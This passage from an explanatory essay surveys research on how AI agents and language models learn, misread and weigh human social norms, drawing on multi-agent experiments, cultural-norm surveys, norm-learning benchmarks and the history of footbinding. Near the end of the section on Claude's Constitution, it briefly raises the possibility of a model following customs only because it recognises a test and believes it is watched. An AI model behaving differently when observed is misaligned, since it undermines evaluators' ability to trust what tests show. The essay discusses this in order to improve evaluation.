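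Working this out for every combination of dozens of possible norms would take too long, so the agents use shortcuts. In some experiments, they obey every norm they consider at least 95% likely. In others, they draw a random set of norms, favoring the more likely ones, and obey that set for several steps before drawing again.

### One update in numbers

An agent learns a norm by watching other agents and checking whether their actions would be more likely if the norm existed. It assumes that the other agents choose according to the Boltzmann model and already know the norms for certain.

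Suppose the learner sees a neighbour walk past an apple on someone else's land. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can ignore later rewards and assume the neighbour could only take the apple, for a reward of 1, or walk past, for a reward of 0. In the experiments, breaking a norm carried a penalty of 1, and each candidate norm started with a probability of 0.05.

If there is no norm, the neighbour walks past with probability 1/(1 + *e*), or about 0.27. If there is one, taking the apple is worth 1 − 1 = 0, so the neighbour is equally likely to take it or walk past. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the norm becomes

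$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.05}{0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.27 \times 0.95} \approx 0.09$$

Ten such observations in a row would raise the probability to 0.96, enough for the learner to start obeying the rule. If the next agent took the apple, the probability would fall to just under 0.95. If an agent took the apple after twenty observations of restraint, the probability would still be above 0.999. A learner like this would treat the Awá man with the bright feathers as breaking a rule. A learner that averaged everyone's behaviour would instead make its own feathers slightly brighter.

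Seeing a neighbour cross bare ground wouldn't change the probability, because the neighbour would do that with or without the norm. The learner gets its evidence from agents that pass up something they want, so it has to know what they want. That was easy in the experiments because every agent valued an apple at 1. It is much harder with the washing rite, because a woman who loves it may behave just like one who feels bound by a rule. Watching more people helps if their tastes differ, but not if everyone in the village loves the rite.

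### What the learner got right and wrong

Oldenburg and Tan tested the method in a world of apple orchards beside a river, adapted from DeepMind's Melting Pot simulator. Apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. One learner spent 300 steps with three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") who followed two prohibitions and three obligations. The learner started with a list of 68 candidate norms that included these five. The researchers ran each version of the experiment 13 times.

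They measured *recall*, the share of the five real norms that the learner accepted, and *precision*, the share of accepted norms that were real.

| Steps watched | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, a typical learner had accepted about four of the five real norms and about nine that were not real. More observation helped it find the real norms, but also increased the share of its accepted norms that were not real.

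Some of the false norms came from regularities that had nothing to do with rules. For example, the learner sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The experienced agents had no such rule. They kept cleaning the river, so it rarely got that dirty. Similarly, a newcomer to a valley where nobody fishes in spring might infer a taboo, when the real reason is that the fish are elsewhere.

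Other false norms overlapped with real ones. If a cleaner cleans the river when it is 41% dirty, this fits a rule to clean at 30%, 35% or 40%. A person who had accepted the first rule would see no need for the other two, but the learner updates each candidate separately, so it accepts all three. These mistakes do little harm, since an agent that cleans at 30% will also satisfy the other rules. An agent that stands still in a dirty world because it thinks moving is forbidden makes a more serious mistake. Oldenburg and Tan found both kinds of error by looking through individual runs and don't report how common each was, so we can't judge from the precision of 0.32 how badly the learner would behave.

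The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer was obliged to pay the cleaner in apples, but had to chase the cleaner to do so and often failed to catch up. After 300 steps, the learner gave the obligation an average probability of only 0.4. A human observer would probably have taken the chase as evidence that the farmer owed something, but the learner considered only whether the payment arrived, and often concluded there was no such rule. Many human duties are hard to fulfil, so a machine that learned this way might conclude that people who keep failing to visit their elderly parents don't think they ought to.

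Oldenburg and Tan contrast the 300 steps with the millions that trial-and-error learners had needed. But their learner had a large advantage because it started with the list of possible norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the world works. An engineer who wanted it to learn Awá customs would first have to think of possible rules about feathers and smoke to include in that list.

### Passing norms on

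In another experiment, agents died and newcomers replaced them. Six agents were alive at a time, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms at the start. Each newcomer initially assigned every norm a probability of 0.05 and had to learn from whoever was alive.

The prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, since a newcomer could watch all five of the others obey it. The obligations disappeared even with lifespans of 600 steps. Each applied to a single role, so a young cleaner had only one older cleaner to learn from. The agents' shortcut for handling uncertainty, which was to draw a new set of norms every 10 steps, may have contributed to the loss. An agent that didn't draw the cleaning norm again would abandon the job halfway. If an agent is 80% sure of an obligation and the work spans three draws, it finishes only about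 half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Agents watching it then have less reason to believe in the obligation, and finish even less often.

People can lose complicated norms too, but they have ways to prevent it. In *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, Yu and Thompson (2026) taught 1,348 people procedures that earlier participants had invented for a parking game. Two partners each chose one of six spaces without seeing the other's choice. They paid heavily if they chose the same space and got a discount if they chose different spaces of the same colour. One procedure was to find the cheapest colour with at least two spaces and take turns using the cheaper space.

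When both partners had learned the same procedure and could talk again halfway through, 59% of pairs kept using it successfully. Pairs who had learned different procedures preserved them well if they could talk again, but tended to simplify or lose them if they couldn't. A typical simplification dropped the turn-taking, so one person always got the cheaper space. Oldenburg and Tan's agents could neither ask questions nor correct each other, so their forgetfulness may be weak evidence about a machine that can ask an old cleaner what the job involves.

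### Norms that nobody intended

Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together with no experienced agents. Each tried out norms it thought possible and took the others' behaviour as evidence of what the norms were. Over 300 steps, the three usually came to agree on some norms without any punishment.

A few of these were useful, such as a rule that egalitarians should clean a dirty river. Many were silly in the technical sense. One of the most common was a ban on moving while facing east, which apparently emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. Oldenburg and Tan think this was probably due to the built-in penalty for breaking norms, which discourages agents from breaking any norm they believe in, whether or not it does any good. They note that silly rules can help stabilise a set of norms, but these agents did not follow them for that purpose.

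This matters for a machine that joins an existing community and accepts nine false norms along with four real ones. In the main experiment, the experienced agents were certain of their norms, so the learner's mistakes couldn't spread. If the other agents were still learning, they might see the learner standing still by a dirty river and conclude that they should too, and a village with many such machines could then acquire customs that no villager wanted.

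### Learning from punishment

A learner that also pays attention to sanctions can see which acts people object to. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) lists research that separates descriptive norms, which are regularities in what agents do, from injunctive norms, which others explicitly reinforce. The bean-planting week that nobody enforces is only a descriptive norm, but a learner that relied on compliance alone could easily mistake it for a rule.

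Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, designed agents that learn from every punishment in their group, including those they didn't witness. Each agent has a *classifier*, a network that estimates the probability that the group would punish someone in a given situation. The agent receives a bonus for punishing when this estimate is 0.5 or more, and a penalty for punishing when the estimate is lower. Köster and colleagues' earlier experiment used fixed taboos, but this one left the agents to develop their own.

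In one game, sixteen agents could plant red, green or blue berries. Each colour grew faster the more of it there was, so everyone gained if the group settled on one. Half the agents liked red berries best and the other half green. An agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey after eating one, so the others could see who was planting and which colour. Two hits in quick succession from a punishing beam removed the target for 25 steps and took 10 points from it.

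Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour than groups without it, and they earned more in total, even after subtracting the points they lost to punishment. They also did better over 10 runs of a second game, in which they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. But some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because a few agents had happened to plant blue and punish idle agents at the start.

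Agents that learned only from what they saw themselves got less information from punishment. They still beat agents with no classifier in the pollution game, but by a smaller margin. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after a while because the groups' early gains otherwise faded, possibly because once punishment had wiped out a behaviour, the classifier got no new examples of it and stopped labelling it as something the group disapproved of.

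A punishment can also be ambiguous. Vinitsky and colleagues compare it to a driver's horn, which can mean "you shouldn't have done that" or "look out". In the games, agents also used the beam to drive rivals away from food, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers may first have learned something like "hit anyone who might reach that berry before you". Because the classifier processed one image at a time, it could learn only norms that leave a visible mark, such as the colour of an agent, and not a rule about order, such as washing the right hand before the left.

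Another option is to write the norms down by hand. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) encoded rules such as "a buyer must pay with cash" and rewarded a robot for following them. A designer can reuse such rules in any shop, but somebody must first state them, and this is often impossible with customs.

### Principles for crossing a road

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied norms that people follow within seconds and could hardly put into words. They had 96 people play a game in which one player steers a pedestrian and the other a car towards the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. Whoever crosses first gets another 50. If they collide, the car's player ends up with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

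The researchers compared the best of 3,456 rounds with the worst and identified three principles. In good rounds, it was clear early who would go first. One player pressed ahead while the other gave way. The player who gave way was usually the one who had started further back or slower. The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions for five language models. The models chose speeds in moments taken from the recorded rounds, while the other player moved as recorded. For three of the models, the principles brought the estimated risk of a collision below the human level without making those models less likely to cross first.

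The models were too slow to play against people directly, so the researchers trained small, fast networks to copy one model's decisions and tested the networks with 24 new participants. With the principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with a bare description of the game, and 43% higher than when two people played. The fourfold figure overstates the principles' effect, because the bare description led to very poor play. The principles raised the score by only 12% over an instruction to put avoiding a collision ahead of crossing first.

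Networks trained to imitate the human players did worse than the one that used the principles. Networks that copied only the best rounds did worse than those that copied a mixture of rounds, probably because the best rounds included no recoveries from a bad start. This supports the idea that a machine needs to represent the norm, not just the behaviour. But the researchers found the principles, not the network, and they don't show that players held one another to those principles, as people do with a norm.

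They could find the principles because the score showed which rounds had gone well. A funeral has no score, so they would have to ask the mourners whether it had gone well, and the mourners might disagree or be unable to explain their judgement.

### Rules, habits and skills

Oldenburg and Tan chose to represent customs as rules because people can combine rules, explain them to each other, argue about them and apply them to new situations. But they suggest that *practices* or *rituals* may be better represented as habits or skills, which an agent can acquire by repetition without any model of the world.

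A machine could learn from a handful of funerals the rule that someone must sing before the burial, but singing a lament as a grandmother does at a wake is a skill that may take years to learn. Oldenburg and Tan point out that producing behaviour that complies with a norm is generally harder than recognising it. Most mourners who notice a wrong note couldn't sing the right one. A function that returns 0 or 1 also cannot record that one lament was better than another, although doing an activity well is central to what MacIntyre means by a practice.

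A machine with only the skill, by contrast, might sing beautifully but not know what to do if the body were lost at sea. It also couldn't tell a visitor what he had done wrong. Leibo and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit norms suggests that people use both forms. Oldenburg and Tan likewise expect a good learner to combine them, but they tested only rules. None of their 68 candidates has a sequence of steps, so we can learn very little about rituals from their results.

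### Why knowing a norm is not enough

Oldenburg and Tan chose the value of *C*, the cost of breaking a norm. If they had set it to 0, the learner would have inferred exactly the same norms but taken every apple it could reach. They acknowledge this. They studied how agents learn what the norms are, and they note that designers can often simply build machines with a motivation to comply.

People may not be able to do that reliably with a more capable system. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) argues that sanctions may fail to deter AI agents, because their motives may be very unlike ours and because people may become unable to disable them. It discusses instead giving them an "internal point of view", the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's term for accepting a rule as a standard for one's own conduct. An agent with this attitude, which a high value of *C* crudely represents, would be disposed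 to comply even when nobody could punish it.

This kind of motivation is crude partly because it applies to whatever norms the agent comes to believe in. The agents that stopped moving when they faced east were strongly motivated to comply. Vinitsky and colleagues gave their agents a built-in motivation to punish whatever their group punished, and the researchers accept that in some games such agents might settle only on harmful or deeply unfair norms. A person who accepts a rule can usually also think about whether it is a good one.

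### What a rule leaves out

A rule can be correct and have a suitable motive, yet still leave out what a custom means to the people who follow it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives the example of AI moderators that rigidly enforce a ban on slurs and exclude members of a minority who are reclaiming a slur as part of their identity. The moderators correctly identify the word as a slur but miss why people object to it, and therefore who may use it.

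A designer could add an exception for this case and for each later one, but someone who understood the custom would have to supply them. If a trader brought black plastic feathers to the Awá village, a machine that had learned the rule "use only dark feathers" would accept them. The men might accept them too, or they might think an arrow with plastic on it was hardly an arrow. They could decide by considering what their arrows are to them, which the machine could not do with only a rule about colour.

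## Whether language models can tell norms from habits

A machine that had read about the Awá might handle the case of the trader's plastic feathers better. Developers train large language models to predict text from an enormous body of human writing, including etiquette guides, ethnographies, religious rulings and complaints about in-laws. The engineer who studied the washing rite had to think of every possible motive himself, and Oldenburg and Tan had to list the possible rules for their learner. A language model can itself suggest rules and reasons, including some given by people who keep the custom.

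The written record has gaps, though. People write a lot about customs they argue about and much less about the ones everyone follows. The record may contain nothing about the customs of a particular office or village.

It therefore helps to distinguish three abilities a model may have: describing customs that people have written about, discovering unfamiliar ones from what people do and what they object to (which researchers call *normative competence*), and giving customs weight when it acts. The profit-seeking florist could describe and discover customs, but would give them weight only when they affected sales.

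### Describing known customs

Models seem to know the everyday norms of the United States well. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, cite a study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants. They then tested whether models also know how norms differ between societies.

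The researchers used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours would be in each of 10 situations, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The behaviours included kissing, flirting, talking and reading a newspaper. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

All four models underestimated how much the societies differed. On average, the spread of their estimates across societies was less than half the spread in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a behaviour. The average correlation between a model's estimates and the survey ranged from 0.23 to 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

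The low correlation is the more serious problem, because someone who knows little about a difference is right to guess that it is small. If *r* is the correlation between a forecaster's estimates and the truth, the estimates that minimise the average squared error have a spread of

$$\text{SD}_{\text{estimates}} = r \times \text{SD}_{\text{truth}}$$

GPT-5's correlation was 0.27, so its estimates should have had about 27% of the survey's spread, but they had 49%. By this rough calculation, the estimates varied more between societies than their accuracy justified, though much less than the survey results did.

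The models were fairly good at telling which societies would object to kissing and flirting, but poor at telling which would object to talking and reading a newspaper. Their accuracy was closely related to how often people objected to a behaviour as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences in what counts as vulgar, but they tested only 15 behaviours and call this interpretation provisional. If it is right, models will be least reliable about customs that people follow without discussing them, such as how loudly to talk on a bus.

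When the researchers didn't name a society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its US ones. But these ratings were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. So the models seem to default to their own version of American norms, which isn't quite accurate.

Asking the models in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. But none of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic. People in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

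The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in a society were students. The high share of students probably doesn't explain the models' errors, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The study also can't show whether the models lack the knowledge or have it but didn't use it when answering these questions, and newer models may do better.

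### Why children copy unnecessary steps

A newcomer can't learn from reading which of a group's unwritten habits are norms. Children have the same problem with almost everything adults do. Many children who saw an adult tap a jar twice with a spoon before unscrewing the lid would tap the jar too. This is called overimitation.

A child who copies an adult by tapping a jar before opening it might think that tapping loosens the lid. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) favoured this kind of explanation, in which children mistake an adult's deliberate actions for causes of the result. Or she might think that tapping is the proper way to open a jar, and that skipping it would be wrong. Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) argued that learning norms explains overimitation, the copying of unnecessary actions, better than mistakes about causes do. If they are right, seeing a jar open without a tap needn't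 change her mind, just as seeing someone eat with his fingers wouldn't convince her that forks are pointless.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, draw on this research and adopt the norm-learning explanation. They also stress that children copy selectively. In a study by Keupp and colleagues (2016), preschoolers copied fewer unnecessary steps when doing so had material costs.

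A hyper-rational agent that suspected the tap was a norm would do much the same, tapping the jar only if the effort was small enough. Copying a habit that turns out not to matter doesn't show poor reasoning when copying it takes almost no effort.

### A debate with an unwritten entry rule

Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly selective. They added a newcomer, Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, to an established group of two copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano. For each difficult multiple-choice exam question, the models gave an initial answer and then exchanged reasoning over several rounds. The newcomer answered more questions correctly when the others shared their reasoning.

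If the newcomer's message followed the group's norm, the others sent the newcomer their reasoning. Otherwise, they replied only "No response." The researchers chose this uninformative sanction because people often punish violations with silence or avoidance, without explaining what went wrong.

They invented 48 norms that were unlikely to have appeared in a model's training data. Some were about format, such as including a light-bulb emoji, writing fewer than 30 words or ending with a farewell. Others required made-up words, such as beginning every message with "gramblix" or writing "drendal" instead of "and". These are silly rules in the technical sense, so the newcomer couldn't infer them from what would be useful or polite.

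The newcomer had 50 questions in which to learn. It mostly watched the others at first, then took part more and more often. In the simplest version, it had only a record of its last 10 discussions. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, didn't solve the problem.

The researchers then added what they call a *normative module*, a second model that edits the newcomer's message before the others see it. They tried four designs:

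- *Direct Edit* rewrites the message to match the patterns in the group's past conversations.
- *Infer + Edit* first describes the norm in a sentence or two, then edits the message to follow that description.
- *Contrastive* compares the members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones to find what the rejected ones lacked.
- *Theory of Mind* keeps notes on what the newcomer and each member seem to believe the norm is.

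The modules improved compliance a great deal, but the improvement varied by model. The newcomer followed the norm about 69% of the time on average when Gemma 4 31B ran the module, compared with about 36% with Qwen3 8B and 35% with GPT-5 nano.

The first version's results don't show that memory can't support norm learning. The newcomer was told to look for constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage, but its instructions didn't mention norms, whereas a person who moves to a new village usually knows that it will have customs. Three of the modules were told that the group followed a hidden norm or criterion, and some of their instructions listed the forms it might take, such as a required symbol. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from telling the system what to look for.

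The compliance rates also depend on factors other than whether a system has learned the norm. Norms that required a small insertion had the highest rate, at 61%, while norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times had a rate of only 17%. A model may have learned to use "true" exactly twice and still miscount. Rates can also differ between norms that are identical except for the required word. With Qwen3 8B running Direct Edit, the newcomer followed the norm of opening with "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the norm of opening with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time.

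### Copying one member's quirks

Wynn and colleagues tested whether the systems could tell a norm from a habit by giving individual members habits that nobody enforced. For example, the norm might be to include a lightning-bolt symbol, while one member also habitually added stars and another kept using the word "side".

A careful observer could tell a norm from a habit. If one member never uses a star and still gets full answers, stars aren't required. The newcomer could also leave out the star once and see whether the others stop talking to it.

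The systems mostly failed to tell norms from quirks. Those that followed the norm more often also copied more quirks, and many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. In the lightning-bolt example, the Theory of Mind module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another example, the norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module concluded that everyone had to say "velmish". The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which focus more on sanctions, copied quirks somewhat less than the others.

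Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers counted a message as overimitation if it contained any of the quirks. A system that independently copies each of three quirks 30% of the time will copy at least one in 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of its messages, so it could seem to prefer quirks to a norm that it follows half the time. Direct Edit was also following its instructions when it copied quirks, since they were to match the group's communication patterns, without specifying which patterns mattered.

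The written descriptions are better evidence because the other three modules had to state the norm. A module can add a star just in case, but if it writes that every response must include one, its description of the group is wrong.

### When copying is costly

The same caution makes less sense when copying leaves less room for the answer, so the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the members wordy quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing an alliterative sentence for every letter of the alphabet before answering. At about eight words a line, a sonnet would use 112 of the newcomer's 200 words. The researchers told both the newcomer and the module about the limit.

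Both accuracy and compliance fell steeply with nearly every module and model, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the emoji. Even with Gemma 4 31B, which had been the strongest model for running the modules, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance each fell by more than half, whichever module it used. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the systems had been imitating indiscriminately all along.

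These losses are the evidence for continued copying, but they may have another cause. A small symbol is harder to notice when every example contains a sonnet or a long list, so a system might miss the norm even if it didn't copy the sonnet. The comparison with children is also loose, because a preschooler who gives up something she wants in order to copy an adult has a different task from a model that must fit an argument into 200 words.

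The experiment tested one newcomer at a time in a group with only two other members, used questions from a single set of exams, and included only norms about the form of a text. A model that fails to notice a required emoji might still notice that everyone goes quiet when it jokes about the dead. Models might also do worse in a real community, where members disagree about the norms and enforce them inconsistently.

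### A café with visible sanctions

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger models with sanctions that were much easier to see. Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the silly-rules model, helped to lead this study and contributed to *Reading the Room*, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

The newcomer moves around a simple map of a café with several other customers and has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café has one hidden norm, out of 50 possible ones. For example, customers may have to leave by the left door, move only on even-numbered turns, queue in a zigzag, or sit in the area for people with their colour of shirt. Nothing stops anyone from breaking the norm, but a red X marks whoever does. At least one other customer doesn't know the norm, so the newcomer may see someone else break it.

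The model has 200 steps to learn the norm, and writes down its best guess as it goes. It then runs new errands in the same café and in a different place, such as a bank or library, but can no longer revise its guess. The researchers arranged these errands so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. A model succeeds only if it finishes the errand without ever breaking the norm.

| | Same café | New place |
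|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol's main difficulty was finding out what the norm was. Four smaller models succeeded on at most 4% of errands.

The human score of 88% is based on only the best result for each norm. The researchers tested 50 people on two norms each, from a set of 25, so about four people attempted each norm. They reported the best results to check that the tasks were possible, so the figure doesn't show how a typical person would compare with Claude Opus 5.

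Models learned mostly by breaking the norm themselves. Their guesses improved less after they saw someone else punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly concluded that customers must not come within six squares of anyone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other customers made 173 such moves without punishment, but the model changed its guess only after it was penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

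The test's design may have contributed to this difference. A model's memory covered only its last ten steps, so it had a record of only about 30 of those 173 moves at any moment, though even 30 should have raised doubts. The model's own penalties also appeared in the prompt as text, while the model had to spot the marks on other customers in an image. Even so, a learner that has to offend people before it understands them would be unsuited to occasions such as funerals.

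### Habits in the café

Li and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just imitating what others did. They chose eight norms on which it had scored 100% and gave all the other customers an extra habit that nobody enforced, such as always leaving by the same door or pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six norms but did worse on the other two, both of which forbade using a particular door.

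This result is more encouraging than the debate experiment's. Everyone shared the habit here, so the model couldn't dismiss it as one customer's quirk. But the researchers tested only one model, and only on norms it had already learned perfectly. Their descriptions of its failures also differ. The main text says the model never mistook the habit for the norm, while the appendix says it seemed to build the habit into one guess, taking the customers' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way.

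Models often added rules of their own even when the researchers hadn't planted a misleading habit. When the researchers divided Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% were neither stated nor implied by the norm. In one case, the model correctly described a queue that bent to the left, then added a required exit route and areas that customers had to avoid. Oldenburg and Tan's learner made the same kind of mistake.

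The success rate doesn't count many of these errors, because a model that obeys an imaginary rule still passes if the rule doesn't prevent it from completing its errand. Staff in an actual café might find this behavior odd but harmless. The error would matter more if the model also had to enforce the norms, because it would reprimand customers for breaking rules that didn't exist.

The researchers then tried to teach the skill directly to a small model, Qwen3-VL 4B. They trained it on 33 of the norms and kept 17 similar ones for the test. The best method trained the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other customers' actions were permitted. It raised the success rate on the new norms from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more from the same training.

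Together, the two studies suggest that the ability to tell norms from habits depends on the model and on how clear the sanctions are. A red X shows who did something wrong and when, while silence shows only that something in a message was wrong. Most human disapproval is probably clearer than silence but less clear than a red X.

### Giving a custom weight

*Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) warns that a model may know that a norm differs between cultures but not apply this knowledge when it answers a user. For example, it could describe the rules of Ramadan correctly, then plan a working lunch for a colleague who is fasting.

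*AdaCultureSafe* (2026) compares models' knowledge of local customs, measured by multiple-choice questions, with how respectful their answers are towards people who keep those customs. Better knowledge of a country's customs did not go with more respectful answers. But the knowledge scores were all close together, which weakens the evidence that knowledge and respect are unrelated. If every student in a class scores between 88 and 90 on a test, the scores can't predict much about them, even if the test measures something important.

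Answering respectfully is not quite the same as giving weight to a custom, either. The florist, for example, could write beautiful condolence cards. The café results don't settle whether models give weight to norms, because the instructions gave them a reason to comply. Each of the two parts of an errand earned 10 points and each violation lost 20, so breaking the norm never produced a net gain. When GPT-5.6 Sol followed a norm that the researchers had told it, it may only have been counting the penalty for a violation, as Oldenburg and Tan's agents did.

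Some developers do want their models to care about more than penalties. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. The company generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It defines good values as genuine care and the practical wisdom to apply it, not a fixed list of correct values.

Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in this document partly because it expects Claude to reason with human concepts, given how much human text went into its training. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a passage in which Anthropic hopes that people from many ethical traditions would recognise Claude's conduct as "nuanced, sensible, open-minded, and culturally savvy". Here the traditions are a standard for judging how Claude behaves, which is different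 from telling it to adopt the customs of any one of them.

Anthropic wants Claude to understand most situations so well that it could work out the company's rules for itself. This preference for judgement suits some customs better than others. A thoughtful guest might work out that she shouldn't joke at a funeral, but she couldn't work out by judgement alone that Awá men use only dark feathers. She would have to learn that from the Awá, and then decide how much it should matter to her.

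The constitution is evidence only of how Anthropic intends its models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it and promises to be open about the differences. The tests described here measure only part of the cultural savvy that Anthropic hopes Claude will have. In the survey comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error of the four models within each society, but the lowest correlation for differences between societies. In the café test, Claude Opus 5 did better than any other model but failed almost half of its errands.

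Neither test shows whether Claude itself gives customs any weight. To find out, researchers would need to watch a model that knows a custom, has something to gain by breaking it, and has no reason to expect a penalty. They would also have to make sure the model didn't recognise the situation as a test, since it might follow the custom only because it thought somebody was watching.

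## Deciding which customs an AI should keep, change or drop

If researchers built a model that respected people's customs even when nobody was watching, it would still have to decide which customs deserve respect, because people keep some they would be glad to lose.

Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years. When a girl was six to eight years old, her mother bent her four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel, and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night until it was about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Mackie (1996) cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten did not survive.

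### Why families kept binding

Footbinding seems to have begun among dancers at the imperial palace, and each class then copied the one above it. By 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place. The Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 with intimidating penalties, but failed completely. Some Chinese people thought it useless but went along with it because a daughter with natural feet could not make a proper marriage.

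Mackie compares this to driving on one side of the road. A religious party in Pakistan, where people drive on the left, once decreed that the pious must drive on the right. After several serious accidents, it withdrew the decree within two weeks. Even if the right were the better side, nobody could safely switch alone.

Invented numbers can illustrate how this applies to marriage. Let *x* be the share of other families who leave their daughters' feet natural. Suppose binding is worth 2*x* to a family, since bound feet are more of an advantage when fewer girls have them, and natural feet are worth 10*x* − 4, since they hurt a girl's prospects less as more families accept them. If every other family binds, binding is worth 0 and natural feet −4, so every family binds. If every other family has stopped, binding is worth 2 and natural feet 6, so no family binds. In either situation, a family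 would do worse by changing alone, though every family would prefer the second.

In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. In the example, if 40% of families make this pledge, natural feet are worth 10 × 0.4 − 4 = 0 to them, the same as when everyone bound, and a larger group would be better off. Until the share passes 50%, other families would still prefer to bind, and so would a member who was willing to break the pledge. Pledging in public therefore helped, because breaking the pledge would damage the family's honour.

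Reformers also taught people that binding was harmful and that the rest of the world didn't do it. If this makes binding worth 1 less and natural feet worth 1 more, the tipping point falls from 50% to 25%. The 40% who have already pledged are then more than enough, and everyone else follows.

This would explain why footbinding ended so quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. But when the anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women, they almost never remembered any campaign against binding. She found that binding had been more common where girls did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and argued that it declined when factory goods replaced those textiles. Mackie replies that the campaigns could have reached villages indirectly, through the example of the elite, and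 that a change in work doesn't explain why binding disappeared for good while other customs concerning women changed unevenly. Both the campaigns and the change in work may have contributed.

Mackie also predicted that pledges could help end infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting practised in parts of north-east Africa. In a later chapter, Mackie reports that villagers in Senegal had come up with pledges against genital cutting without knowing about his article, and that the idea was spreading from village to village. The prediction's success is better evidence than an explanation made after the event, although a few successes don't show how often pledges work.

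### What a learner would have concluded

A machine that inferred values from Chinese families' behaviour in 1889 would have had very consistent data. In the example, footbinding is worth 4 more than natural feet when everyone else binds. Under the Boltzmann model with *β* at 1, families would then bind about 98% of the time. From that rate, the machine would infer that binding was worth 4 more to them than natural feet.

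This correctly describes what each family wanted while the others were binding their daughters' feet. But all of them would have been better off if they had stopped together, and the machine couldn't learn this by watching, because no family ever had that choice. If it equated the practice with what people valued, it might have helped parents bind more effectively and treated the pledge societies as a threat to local values. Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can sustain almost any behaviour also applies here, where the penalty for not binding was poorer marriage prospects.

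In a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students, about 60% of the women and 58% of the men favored abolishing female genital cutting, yet 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. An AI that looked only at their plans would have missed that most of them favored abolishing the practice.

Asking people is an improvement, but their answers depend on what they know. Mackie describes *belief traps*, in which a belief is too risky for anyone to test. Many Chinese people thought footbinding was good for health and fertility, and a mother could discover they were wrong only by risking her daughter's chance to marry. Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation had nothing to compare their experience with. They told an interviewer that they urinated normally, and when she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes.

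An AI should also recognize that families who bound their daughters' feet valued something worth protecting. In UC San Diego's *It takes a village or 10*, Mackie says that love leads parents to have their daughters' genitals cut and will also lead them to stop. Chinese parents similarly wanted their daughters to marry well. Reformers ended the painful custom of footbinding but left much of what it served in place. Parents still wanted good marriages for their daughters, and they still arranged 54% of the marriages in a survey of city dwellers who had married between 1900 and 1938.

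### What people would want if they knew more

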